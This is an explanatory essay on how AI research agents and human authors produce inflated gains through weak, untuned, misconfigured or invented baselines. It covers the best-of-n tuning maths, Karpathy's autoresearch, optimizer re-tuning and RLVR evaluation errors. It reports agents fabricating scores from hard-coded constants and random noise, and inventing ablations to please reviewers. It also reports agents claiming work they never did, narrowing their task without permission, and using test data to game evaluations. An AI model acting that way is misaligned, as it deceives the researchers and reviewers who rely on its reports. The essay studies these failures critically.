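### Scores without a run

The worst case is a baseline that has a score in the table but was never run. Zhang and colleagues report that Kimi Code did this, citing its paper on UniSched, a system for assigning tasks to processors. Their detailed account of that paper describes other faults: the results and settings don't match the files, the code that classifies tasks has bugs, and the system moved tasks between processors when the paper's argument implies that it shouldn't have. The account doesn't identify the baselines that never ran, so the example is good evidence that the paper is unreliable but weaker evidence that it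 reported scores for baselines that were never run.

Another Kimi Code paper, on adapting image classifiers to new data, reported scores that did not come from an experiment. Its code contained benchmark results typed in as constants and generated the scores for each "run" by drawing random numbers around them. The published results matched the constants almost exactly. To a reader, the scatter would have looked like normal variation between training runs.

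If code like this produces a baseline's score, relating the reported gain to the baseline's shortfall no longer helps much, because the agent can invent any score and therefore any gain.

Researchers can legitimately copy a baseline's score from an earlier paper if the two experiments have the same setup and the new paper cites the source. Copying is a fault when the setups differ, or when the paper presents the copied score as the result of its own run. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes outright invention from errors in which the number is real but belongs to another run.

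These faults enter during execution or writing, and they leave a contradiction between the paper and the files. For example, the paper may report a score that has no log, or the code may contain a constant where it should calculate a value. Reviewers need the files to find these contradictions. *Beyond the Text* (2026) examined 188 repositories produced by AutoSOTA, the system that optimises existing code, and found that 92 didn't have enough evidence for a reliable check. In 79 of those, the dataset or trained model was unavailable. The results may still be correct, but no one can confirm them from what was released.

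### One genuine baseline and no others

Some systems avoid invented and badly reproduced baselines by starting from working code. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a published paper with its source files and code, and tries to improve on the paper's method. The system worked from three papers, two about recognising images that belong to none of the categories a model knows and one about detecting whether a text was in a language model's training data. In each case the baseline was the published method, run from its existing code with minor modifications.

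Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of the system to Agents4Science, a 2025 conference where AI systems are both the main authors and the reviewers. The reviewers generally found the work technically sound and praised its ablations, but criticized its lack of comparisons with other methods and its limited improvements over the baseline. The conference rejected the submissions.

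Miyai and colleagues accepted the criticism and replied that autonomous systems could not yet choose suitable baselines and reproduce them accurately, so a person would have to help. Their system used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, so that judgement may not hold for current models.

To check that an idea was original, the system searched for papers that cited the baseline or proposed something similar, which is where a newer and better method would be most likely to appear. It used these papers to adjust its idea and distinguish it from earlier work, but each experiment still measured success only against the paper the system had started from. One of these starting papers dates from 2023. If anyone had improved on it since, part of the reported gain was progress the field had already made.

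Asking a paper-writing agent for more experiments can lead it to fabricate them. When an automated reviewer called for more thorough ablation studies, the agent often invented them, and the review score rose. Miyai and colleagues told the agent not to make up data and gave it well-organised summaries of the real results. This helped, but two of the finished papers still described side experiments that were never run.

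The invented numbers and claims appeared in the ablations and analysis, not in the main results, so the central comparison in these papers was real. But a reviewer who asks for a missing baseline puts the agent under the same pressure as one who asks for an ablation, and without access to the files, the reviewer couldn't tell a real result from an invented one. For one of the three starting papers, Miyai and colleagues chose a version that an automated reviewer scored at 6 over the system's versions scored at 6.25 and 6.50, because the higher-scoring ones contained more invented numbers and claims.

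### Ideas that omit the comparison

Missing baselines were a problem even when language models only proposed experiments and didn't run them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers saw 49 ideas written by experts, 49 by a language model, and 49 by a language model with a human expert doing the final ranking. They judged the model's ideas significantly more novel than the experts'.

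Zhang and colleagues drew on this study when they wrote their guidelines, which warn that "missing baselines and unrealistic assumptions are common failures" in AI-generated ideas. The agents in ResearchArena had this warning in their instructions before they chose a topic, but it did not prevent such failures.

In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned ideas written by either people or a language model to 43 expert researchers. Each expert spent more than 100 hours implementing one idea and wrote a four-page paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers blind. On many measures the ranking reversed, with the human ideas scoring higher than the model's.

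This shows that a proposal reveals little about the result, and a comparison that is only described in a proposal is easy to get wrong. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of missing baselines. Because human experts ran the experiments, it also can't show whether an agent would have noticed a missing baseline and added it. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no later results from either test.

### Later counts

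*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often these failures occur. The researchers ran eight combinations of model and scaffold on 100 tasks taken from published science in seven fields, for a total of 800 runs. An AI judge with access to all the files then checked each run for 45 kinds of failure and found a "baseline and ablation deficit" in 374 runs (47%).

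Like the mismatch rates from ResearchArena, this figure combines missing baselines with missing ablations. The label also covers other problems. In one of the paper's examples, the agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network but withheld the most useful inputs from the network, so the baseline was present but badly handicapped. Another example shows poor judgement but has little to do with baselines. The agent spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it was already ahead and neglected the one that was lowering its score.

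The judge adds some uncertainty. On 50 runs that human experts had labelled, its agreement with them was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That figure covers all 45 failures, and Fei and colleagues don't give a separate figure for this label. They also treat the group of failures this label belongs to as less certain than the rest.

In one of their cases, an agent forecasting the heating and cooling load of buildings identified a missing baseline but did not add it. The agent reported that its simple model had 22.4% less error than a neural network, but the network was barely better than always predicting the average. In the paper's review section, the agent wrote that the network baseline was almost certainly broken, which made the headline finding "uninterpretable". It also called for a comparison with a naive forecast that repeats the last value, which would have taken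 one line of code. The agent neither added this comparison nor repaired the network, and it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

The most recent count, by Lee and colleagues, covers nine agents that each attempted 15 follow-up studies. Their AI judge found misreported baseline results in 15 of the 135 submissions. Twelve of these came from the three open-weight models, two from Claude Opus 5 and one from Claude Opus 4.8. The judge found none in submissions from Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra.

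False claims of completed work were more common, affecting 68 submissions, but they varied just as widely between agents. Kimi K3 made them in 12 of its 15 submissions and GPT-6 Astra in one. GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, so its low count calls for some caution. Together with the large differences between agents in ResearchArena, this variation suggests that better models can largely avoid inventing comparisons.

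The same is not yet true of outdated or missing baselines. Lee and colleagues gave each agent the original paper, its code and data, and a list of conditions that the follow-up had to meet, so the agents had much less freedom to pick a convenient baseline. Even so, the researchers read 64 submissions by hand and found 21 in which the agent had reduced the scope of its task without permission, for example by substituting an easier comparison.

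No published audit has counted outdated baselines separately. ResearchArena would be a reasonable place to start, because its 117 papers are public along with their code and logs. An auditor could list the methods named in each related-work section, check which ones apply to the same task, and count how many appear in the results table. That would give a rate for three agents, all running models from early 2026 and working in computer science. Measuring how much the omissions inflated the reported gains would take longer, because it would require running the missing methods.

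## Tuning the new method but not the baseline

Even a recent, relevant baseline can be weak if the agent runs it only once. The new method usually goes through many versions, and the results table shows the best one. If the agent tries fifty versions of the new method and only one of the baseline, the new method will probably score higher even when it is no better.

### The best of n tries

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how the expected best score grows with the number of tries. Suppose a researcher picks n configurations at random, and write F(v) for the probability that a single configuration scores v or less. The best of the n scores v or less only if all of them do, so

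P(best of n ≤ v) = F(v)ⁿ

F(v) is a probability, so raising it to a higher power makes it smaller unless it is 0 or 1. A low best score therefore becomes less likely as n grows. Averaging over the distribution of best scores gives the expected best score.

Take a method whose configurations have scores spread evenly from 70 to 80. Then F(v) = (v − 70)/10. The expected best score is 80 minus the area under F(v)ⁿ between 70 and 80, which comes to

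E[best of n] = 80 − 10/(n + 1)

On average, n random scores divide the range into n + 1 equal gaps, and the best score is one gap below the top.

Now give this method two names and compare it with itself. One copy, the "new method", gets fifty tries and has an expected score of 79.8. The other copy is the baseline, and its expected score depends on how many tries it gets:

| Tries for the baseline | Expected best score | Apparent gain of the copy with fifty tries |
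|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 78.3 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 79.1 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 79.5 | 0.3 |
| 50 | 79.8 | 0.0 |

When the baseline gets only one try, the experiment shows a gain of 4.8 points between two identical methods, entirely because of the extra search. If both copies get twenty tries, each has an expected score of 79.5 and the gain disappears, apart from chance differences in any one comparison. The budgets don't have to match exactly to remove most of the false gain. In this example, giving the baseline ten tries removes about 85% of it.

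Fresh test data wouldn't expose the problem. Testing on it removes the part of a high validation score that came from luck, but the configurations in this example really do differ in quality, so the best of fifty will still beat an average one on the test set. It would be wrong to credit that difference to the method.

Real scores are rarely spread so evenly, so Dodge and colleagues estimate F from the scores a search has already produced, which requires no further training. Suppose four configurations scored 70, 74, 76 and 80. Under the formula, the best of two random draws has a 1/16 chance of being 70, 3/16 of being 74, 5/16 of being 76 and 7/16 of being 80, for an expected score of 77.0. The expected score of a single draw is the average of the four, 75.0.

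The estimate tends to be a little low because it allows the same configuration to be drawn twice. For four draws from these four scores, it gives 78.6, although the best score was 80. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) critiqued the estimator. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) compared three estimators, including this one, in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, and found that the two biased ones led to the fewest wrong conclusions about which model was better.

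Giving both methods the same tuning budget removes the false gain between identical methods, but when the methods differ, the winner can still depend on the size of that budget. Suppose a rival to the method above has scores spread evenly from 60 to 82. With one try each, the rival's expected score is 71, compared with 75 for the method above. With five tries each, both have an expected best score of 78.3. With twenty, the rival is ahead, 81.0 to 79.5.

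Dodge and colleagues found that the best-performing method can change with the computing budget. They ran 50 random configurations each of logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) and a convolutional neural network on a task that sorts sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had higher expected accuracy with up to about ten tries, and the neural network had higher expected accuracy with more. In another experiment, they compared three ways of feeding words into a classifier. The simplest, a fixed list of numbers for each word, was best with less than two hours of computing. Features from a pretrained language model were best between about six hours and a day, and with ten days it was better to train that language model further on the task.

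Like Lucic and colleagues, Dodge and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the whole curve of expected score against budget, along with details such as how the researchers chose the settings. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything on their list of what to report.

The formula only holds for random, independent tries, but an agent reads each result before choosing its next change. Searches that use earlier results often find good settings faster, so fifty tries by an agent may find better settings than fifty random ones. The calculation above would then understate the advantage of the method the agent tunes.

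### An agent that searches overnight

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, gives an agent a small language model and lets it look for improvements to the training code. (Andrej Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees.) The agent works in a loop:

1. It runs the original training code once and records the validation score. The score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.
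2. It edits the one file it may change, which contains the model, the optimizer and the training loop.
3. It trains the edited version for exactly five minutes.
4. If the score improved, it keeps the edit, and the edited version becomes the one to beat. Otherwise it discards the edit.
5. It goes back to the second step and continues until someone stops it.

This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or a hundred in a night. The original code is run once, and all the other runs go to modified versions of it.

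The agent may change anything in the file, so it mixes changes to settings with new ideas. In one run of 83 experiments, whose log Garry's List reproduces, the agent kept 15 improvements. The first two were ordinary tuning: halving the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each update) and lengthening the final phase of training, in which the learning rate falls.

The five-minute limit makes the experiments in one run directly comparable, whatever the agent changes. It also favors settings that suit five-minute runs on that machine. Halving the batch size, for example, allowed more updates in the same time. Settings chosen for longer training could perform poorly under this limit even if they suit their original purpose.

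Karpathy then ran the loop for two days. According to Kahn's *The Karpathy Loop* (2026), the agent did 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy applied all 20 to a model twice as deep. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the time this model took to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model from OpenAI, fell about 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

The transfer to a larger model is good evidence that the improvements weren't just luck. An agent that keeps whichever of 700 runs score well will keep some changes that helped only by chance, but those shouldn't make a different model train faster. Anyone who trains that model will also now finish sooner.

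The 11% improvement is weaker evidence that the agent discovered anything new, because some of the gain came from repairing oversights. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat's leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the model's attention mechanism and a group of weights that had no regularisation, the usual protection against overfitting. The improvement also doesn't show that an agent was necessary, because nobody ran 700 tries of a conventional automated search on the original code. Some critics made this point at the time.

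The run is perhaps most useful as a measure of how far a baseline can fall short. Karpathy had already tuned the starting code carefully by hand, and it still took about 1.12 times as long as it needed to. If a researcher had used those two days to develop a new attention layer, letting the agent adjust everything around it, and had then compared the result with the untouched code, the paper could have reported an 11% saving even if the new layer did nothing. A second round of the same search cut the time to 1.65 hours, so even the improved code had been some way from its best.

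According to Kahn, Shopify chief executive Tobias Lütke ran the loop overnight on a company model and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments. The gain is hard to interpret without knowing how well tuned the model already was.

Some agents tune less persistently. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee et al., 2026) studied two agent systems, AIDE and ML-Master, on nine tabular prediction tasks. The agents often stopped after a few working solutions and skipped tuning, although they had plenty of computing time left. Adding tuning instructions to AIDE's prompt improved its average score on seven of the nine tasks.

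The two largest of these improvements probably came mainly from preventing failed runs rather than from better settings. Au and colleagues report a gain of 0.384 on one task where, without the instructions, only six of AIDE's ten runs produced a valid submission. Those six averaged 0.969. Counting the four failures as zero lowers the average to 0.581, and adding 0.384 brings it to 0.965, about what the successful runs already scored. The same calculation reproduces the second-largest gain, 0.218.

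An agent that doesn't tune its own solution unless told to is unlikely to tune a baseline either. The comparison is still unequal, because each round of edits gives the new method another try, even if the agent never searches over learning rates. None of these studies counts how many tries an agent gives each side, so the typical size of the imbalance is unknown.

### What tuning did to claimed speedups

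The clearest measurement of how much equal tuning can shrink published gains comes from human researchers' work on optimizers. Wen and colleagues found that the claimed speedups over AdamW were much too large and traced a good part of the excess to a single hyperparameter.

Many optimizer papers trained models of about 100 million parameters with AdamW settings taken from the GPT-3 recipe, including its peak learning rate of 0.0006. Wen and colleagues found that tuning the learning rate alone could make AdamW almost twice as fast. One of their well-tuned AdamW runs, on a model of similar size, used 0.008, more than ten times the recipe's value. At least five papers that used the recipe claimed a twofold speedup. A new optimizer with no advantage could have matched that claim if its inventors had tuned it well and left AdamW at the recipe's settings.

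To make a fairer comparison, Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers one hyperparameter at a time, starting near the settings in each optimizer's original paper. They tried every value on a list for one hyperparameter while holding the rest fixed, and switched to the best value if it lowered the validation loss by more than 0.003. They cycled through the hyperparameters until no change met that threshold. In one example, AdamW started with a loss of 3.298. Doubling the warm-up, the early phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 3.282, and halving the batch size lowered it to 3.263.

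A full hyperparameter search at every model size would have taken too much compute. For larger models, the researchers retuned only the hyperparameters whose best values had changed with scale, and for the largest they predicted those values from the trend. They checked this for AdamW with a full search at 1.2 billion parameters, and the predicted settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

They measured speed by the amount of training data. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens (word fragments) to reach the loss that another optimizer reaches with 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimizer exceeded 1.4 on models of up to about half a billion parameters. Earlier papers had also tested models in this range, so better tuning of the baseline most plausibly explains most of the drop from 2. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup fell further, to 1.1. AdamW was well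 tuned at both sizes, so the real advantage seems to shrink as models grow.

The paper that introduced the Soap optimizer was one of the few that had tuned AdamW separately, and its claim of 1.4 was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

Each optimizer needs its own tuning because the best settings can differ between optimizers. Weight decay, which shrinks a model's weights slightly at every update, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer. Small tuning errors can also change the ranking. When Wen and colleagues doubled Soap's learning rate from its best value, Soap lost its advantage over another optimizer.

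Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the experiment is wrong. The paper that introduced the optimizer Sophia had tuned AdamW's learning rate, but its code didn't fully shuffle the training data. This made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling. In Wen and colleagues' setup, Sophia showed no significant speedup on models below half a billion parameters.

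Careful tuning hasn't settled every question about these optimizers. A study by Semenov and colleagues from about the same time found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon, one of the fastest optimizers in Wen and colleagues' tests. Wen and colleagues think the main reason is batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million. For larger models, Semenov and colleagues also reused learning rates from smaller ones, which were lower than the values Wen and colleagues found best. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from one side of the disagreement, and Wen and colleagues call their investigation initial.

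The result also depends on whether the comparison holds tokens or time equal. Ranganath points out that an optimizer can make more progress per token but take longer per step. Wen and colleagues count tokens, and they cite earlier work showing that good code can keep the extra computation of the fastest optimizers below 10%. That hardly matters for a small model with a speedup of 1.4, but at 1.2 billion parameters, where the speedup is only 1.1, an overhead close to 10% would cancel nearly all of it.

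### Agents against twenty published baselines

For research agents, the best evidence on tuning comes from Agent4Sci, a set of 25 tasks that *Automating ML for Science* uses to test whether agents can improve published scientific models. The tasks cover 20 benchmarks in 11 fields, from carbon storage in forests to the search for dark matter.

For each benchmark, the researchers reproduced the best available published model as the baseline. They then gave the agent the paper, the working code, the training and validation data, eight high-end graphics processors and twelve hours to improve the score. A separate agent scored the result on test data that the first agent never had access to, and a third read the logs for signs of cheating.

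A pilot study with unprepared code prompted these precautions. Agents gamed the evaluation on 5 of its 12 tasks, for instance by using the test data or by reporting results on a favourable part of it. In the main experiment, the auditing agents flagged no runs.

At least one agent beat the baseline on each of the 20 benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average improvement, 10.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 9.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro with 6.8% and Codex running GPT-5.4 with 4.4%. These are relative improvements, so a score that rises from 50 to 55 counts as 10%.

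The 20-out-of-20 result takes the best of four agents on each benchmark, which is a small case of picking the best of n. Opus alone improved 18 of the 20. Its median gain was 5.6%, but two very large gains dominate its average: 64.4% on PFDelta, a benchmark on power flow in electricity grids, and 46.4% on Mars-Bench, a benchmark on images of Mars.

An agent that copied its baseline scores from the papers instead of reproducing them could have reported about twice the improvement on DART-Eval and well over twice on MassSpecGym. On DART-Eval, a benchmark about DNA, the original paper trained only a small set of weights added to its model. Agent4Sci trained all of the model's weights, which raised the baseline from 0.515 to 0.544. Opus reached 0.577, a gain of 6.1% over the reproduction but 12.0% over the published score. On MassSpecGym, which is about identifying molecules, Agent4Sci changed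 the rule for choosing which saved version of the model to keep, and the baseline rose from 14.64 to 16.14. Opus's gain there was 7.6% over the reproduction, and it would have been 18.6% over the published score.

Most of the agents' changes were routine engineering. The researchers classified the methods of three of the agents, and hyperparameter tuning was the most common kind of change for each. Ideas specific to the scientific problem were rare. This raises the question of how much the agents would have gained by tuning alone.

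The answer depends partly on how well the original authors had tuned the baselines. The source papers for seven of the 20 describe a systematic search over hyperparameters, and three more describe tuning on validation data or something equivalent. The other ten give only fixed settings, though their authors may have tuned by hand without reporting it.

### Letting the agent do nothing but tune

The researchers used Opus to run the tuning-only control, with equal hardware and time, on six of the benchmarks. The agent could use random search and Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new configuration based on earlier scores. It could adjust only the hyperparameters listed in the baseline's configuration, not the architecture, the loss or any other part of the method's structure. They also repeated the unrestricted experiment three times on each of the six benchmarks, which gives four unrestricted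 runs per benchmark for comparison.

| Benchmark | Baseline's settings in the source paper | Unrestricted gain, mean of four runs | Tuning-only gain | Share recovered by tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DART-Eval | Fixed | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| TIDMAD | Fixed | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| ATAT | Tuned on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| CheMixHub | Systematic search | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Mars-Bench | Systematic search | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
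| PFDelta | Systematic search | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |

Tuning recovered nearly half of the gain on the two benchmarks whose baselines had fixed settings, and about a tenth on the three whose baseline settings came from a search. The figure for ATAT, a benchmark for classifying objects in the night sky, means very little because the unrestricted gains there ranged from −0.3% to 0.9%, which left hardly anything to recover.

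Tuning alone gained about as much on average on the fixed baselines (2.7% and 3.5%) as on the searched ones (1.4%, 4.3% and 4.6%). The shares differ mainly because the unrestricted agent gained much more on the benchmarks with searched baselines. Percentages on different measures aren't strictly comparable, but the table gives little reason to think that the fixed baselines had more room for tuning, or that the original searches had used up the available gains.

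The sample is also very small, with two benchmarks in one group and three in the other. The researchers chose all six to cover a wide range of improvements rather than at random. The paper reports only one tuning-only result for each, and the unrestricted runs show how much a single result can vary. On PFDelta, the four gains were 64.4%, 65.3%, 32.5% and 29.4%, depending on whether the agent found a better training objective.

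The same computing time allowed far more tries on some benchmarks than on others. Eight processors running for twelve hours provide 96 processor-hours, enough for about 56 runs on DART-Eval but only 21 on ATAT if every run took as long as the baseline's. Each ATAT run would also cover only one of the five data splits that make up the score. On CheMixHub, where two of the three tasks train in minutes, the agent could have tried hundreds of configurations. A small gain from tuning alone on a slow benchmark could therefore mean either that the baseline was already good or that the search was too short.

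The control shows that most of the agent's gain on CheMixHub, Mars-Bench and PFDelta came from something other than the hyperparameters the control could adjust, though not necessarily from a new idea.

### A well-tuned baseline that was the wrong choice

One of the two tasks in Mars-Bench is to find cones, a type of landform, in images of Mars. The baseline used RetinaNet, an object detection method from 2017. Opus replaced it with Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, and the detection score rose 84%, from 16.5 to 30.4. The benchmark's overall gain of 46.4% is an average over the two tasks, and the detection task accounts for about nine tenths of it.

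The source paper had searched for good hyperparameters, so this baseline wasn't untuned. It was weak because an older and widely known detector did much better on the same task. If the baseline's proper score is the best that any relevant existing method would reach, then nearly all of the 13.9-point improvement is baseline shortfall. (*Automating ML for Science* also mentions a stronger backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, but that too would be an existing component.)

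A tuning-only control can't detect this kind of shortfall, because it leaves the method unchanged. On Mars-Bench it recovered 4.3%, and a reader who relied on it might credit the remaining 42 percentage points to the agent's research. It also misses bugs in the baseline's code, such as the missing scaling factor that Karpathy's agent fixed, and standard techniques that the original work happened not to use.

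The agent's task was to raise the score, and choosing a better detector is a sensible way to do that. The result is misleading only if someone presents it as evidence for a new method. The case for a real advance is stronger on PFDelta, because the agent built the physical error that the benchmark measures into the model's training objective. But it also tripled the weight of one loss term and changed the learning-rate schedule, and the paper doesn't separate the effects of the three changes.

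### More computation for one side

An agent can also give its method more training than the baseline gets. On CarbonGlobe, a task of predicting how much carbon forests will store, the baseline was a single model called DeepED that took 4.5 processor-hours to train. Opus submitted an ensemble of 14 DeepED models, which combines their predictions so that some of their errors cancel out. The ensemble took about 49 processor-hours, roughly eleven times as much as the baseline, and reduced the error by 14.7%, from 0.604 to 0.515.

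Ensembles of almost any model tend to beat a single copy, so this comparison doesn't show how much Opus improved DeepED itself. A fairer baseline would be an ensemble of 14 unmodified DeepED models, because any remaining gain would come from the agent's other changes, but the paper doesn't report that comparison. The tuning-only control, which the researchers didn't run on CarbonGlobe, wouldn't have answered the question either, because giving both searches the same time limit doesn't ensure that the resulting models use the same amount of compute.

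Large gains don't always require more computation. In another version of the experiment, Opus received extra instructions that encouraged bolder ideas and told it not to spend time on the baseline. On CarbonGlobe, it switched to a different kind of model that predicts all the years at once instead of one after another. An ensemble of eight of these took less than six processor-hours to train and reduced the error to 0.391. It also made predictions about 500 times faster than the baseline. The ensemble had eight models to the baseline's one, but the two took similar amounts of computation to train, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the 35% gain.

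In a much longer search on the same benchmark, the researchers gave Codex the extra instructions and three days. It trained 80 to 100 models and built an ensemble from 1,449 sets of predictions by repeatedly adding whichever set most improved the validation score. The validation error fell by 37%, to 0.379, but the error on the hidden test data was 0.753, 25% worse than the baseline. The researchers blame overfitting to the validation data, although they list the test result as a single model's, so the two numbers may not describe the same system. If Codex had been writing a paper with only the validation data, it could have reported the 37% reduction as its main result.

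## Wrongly configured reference implementations

An agent can choose the right baseline and give it plenty of tries, and still get a score that is too low because of an error in the code or settings. The error makes the reported gain too large if it hurts the baseline more than the new method, which can happen when the new method runs on different code or when its training makes up for the error. If the error lowers both scores by two points, the reported gain stays the same.

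| Configuration error | Effect on the baseline | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Old or faulty library version | Lower score, sometimes by several points | The version number; a training curve that differs from another library's |
| Wrong preprocessing | Lower score, sometimes close to chance | Inputs with the wrong range or size |
| Different data split | Higher or lower score | Different example counts; other methods' scores shift too |
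| Wrong prompt or answer format | Lower score | Many responses in which the scoring program finds no answer |
| Too little training | Lower score | A validation score that is still rising when training stops |
| Settings from another dataset or model size | Usually a lower score | The same configuration file in two different experiments |
| Slow reference code | Exaggerated speedup for the new method | A standard library does the same job much faster |

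Configuration errors are harder to notice when they lower accuracy only slightly. An image classifier trained on pixel values from 0 to 1 may do little better than chance on values from 0 to 255, which makes the error obvious. Cropping the images slightly differently might lower its accuracy by two points, and the result would look ordinary.

### Models that scored too low before training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model attempts each problem, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds of response that earn rewards. The baseline is the same model before this training. It should be hard to get wrong, because nobody has to build or train it.

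In a 2025 analysis of seven popular papers on the technique, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that most reported scores for the untrained models well below those in the models' official releases or in standardised evaluations. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored lower than the untrained one did when properly evaluated. Possible causes include a poor prompt format, a program that fails to recognise correct answers, an unsuitable sampling temperature (which controls how random the output is) and a length limit that cuts responses off. Chandak and colleagues had to guess which of these applied from what each paper disclosed.

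Spurious Rewards, one of the seven papers, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, even though its training rewards were random. The paper's starting score was about 49%. The standardised evaluation that Chandak and colleagues relied on gives the same model 64.3%, and two other reinforcement-learning projects measured 63.6% and 64.8%.

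With 64.3% as the proper score, the baseline's shortfall is about 15.3 points. Subtracting it from each of the paper's gains gives:

| What the training rewarded | Reported gain | Score after training | Gain over 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 77.8 | 13.5 |
| The model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 75.5 | 11.2 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.6 | 73.6 | 9.3 |
| Correct answers to a single example | 24.4 | 73.4 | 9.1 |
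| Random responses | 21.4 | 70.4 | 6.1 |
| The right answer format | 16.4 | 65.4 | 1.1 |

The shortfall accounts for about half of the gain from rewarding correct answers, nearly three quarters of the gain from random rewards and almost all of the gain from format rewards. With the shortfall subtracted, the gain from rewarding correct answers is more than twice the gain from random rewards, up from a third larger.

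However, the last column mixes two evaluations, since the trained models' scores come from the original paper's setup and the 64.3% comes from a better one. If the better setup would also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, the original gains would stand. Settling this requires scoring all the models the same way, so Chandak and colleagues asked researchers to release their trained models and individual responses.

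There is reason to think a better setup would help the untrained model more than the trained one. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 base models improved immediately by about 60% when the researchers left out the chat template, the standard text placed around a question to mark who is speaking. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gains from training largely reflect adaptation to this template, with training mostly bringing the model up to the score it could already reach without the template.

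Format doesn't explain all of the improvement in scores. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), another of the seven papers, tested this by rewarding the model whenever a program could find an answer in its response, right or wrong. In the paper's ordinary training runs, scores on some tests, including MATH-500, kept rising after the model's answer formatting had stopped improving.

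### Scoring both models in the same way

Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, did the re-scoring with released models. The study concerns answer extractors, the programs that find the answer in a model's response and compare it with the key. Many look for a box, the mark-up mathematicians use to frame a final result. On one multiple-choice science question, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained version put the letter B in a box. Both were right, but an extractor that reads only boxes credited only the trained model.

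Over 500 such questions, that extractor reported a gain of 30.6 points. Lyu's own extractor, which also accepts answers stated in the text, found a gain of 9.8 points in the same responses. The difference, 20.8 points, is what Lyu calls the format gain. It can be written as

format gain = points missed for the untrained model − points missed for the trained model

where a missed point is one that the box-only extractor fails to award and the more flexible one awards. If the extractor missed 15 points for both models, the format gain would be zero.

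Lyu pooled 46 comparisons across four pairs of trained and untrained models and three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. Accounting for answer format reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format explained 82% of it. When two language models independently read a sample of the responses, with a third settling disagreements, the estimated share was 77%. When the prompt asked for a boxed answer, the share fell only to 79%.

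The 82% pools only comparisons with a clear reported gain. Including every comparison with a non-zero gain lowers the share to 75%. Lyu also chose which extractors to apply to which benchmarks, so the 82% isn't a correction to any published score. It also doesn't hold for every model, since almost none of the gain came from format on a pair of models with 32 billion parameters.

The result doesn't explain the low starting score on MATH-500 either. On mathematics problems, both models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that Lyu's extractor could parse, and the format gain was close to zero for extractors that detect only boxed answers. The template, the length limit or some other setting would have to explain the low score.

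A results table should name the extractor because the choice can substantially change the measured gain. For the same models, benchmark and prompt, the largest and smallest gains measured with different extractors were typically 15 points apart. The effect of a length limit is even easier to see. In Lyu's study, nearly all of the responses from one small untrained model ran until they hit the limit, so its score would have been a poor measure of its knowledge.

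### Bugs in shared training code

A baseline that needs training can also go wrong during training. The standard way to train a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by reinforcement learning. Many papers have claimed better results from mixing the two stages. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* that two software bugs had weakened the fine-tuned baselines behind many of these claims.

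The more damaging bug was in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library. When a batch of examples doesn't fit in a processor's memory, the library splits it into pieces, computes how each piece should change the model's weights, and adds the results. With one memory-saving option switched on, DeepSpeed passed only the first piece's result to the optimizer, so if it split a batch into eight pieces, seven eighths of the examples had no effect on the weights. The bug entered the library in September 2024 and produced no error message.

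The other bug made a library called OpenRLHF average the loss incorrectly. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0 and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The average over all the tokens is 1.1, but OpenRLHF would have averaged the two averages and got 1.5, giving the shorter piece far too much weight.

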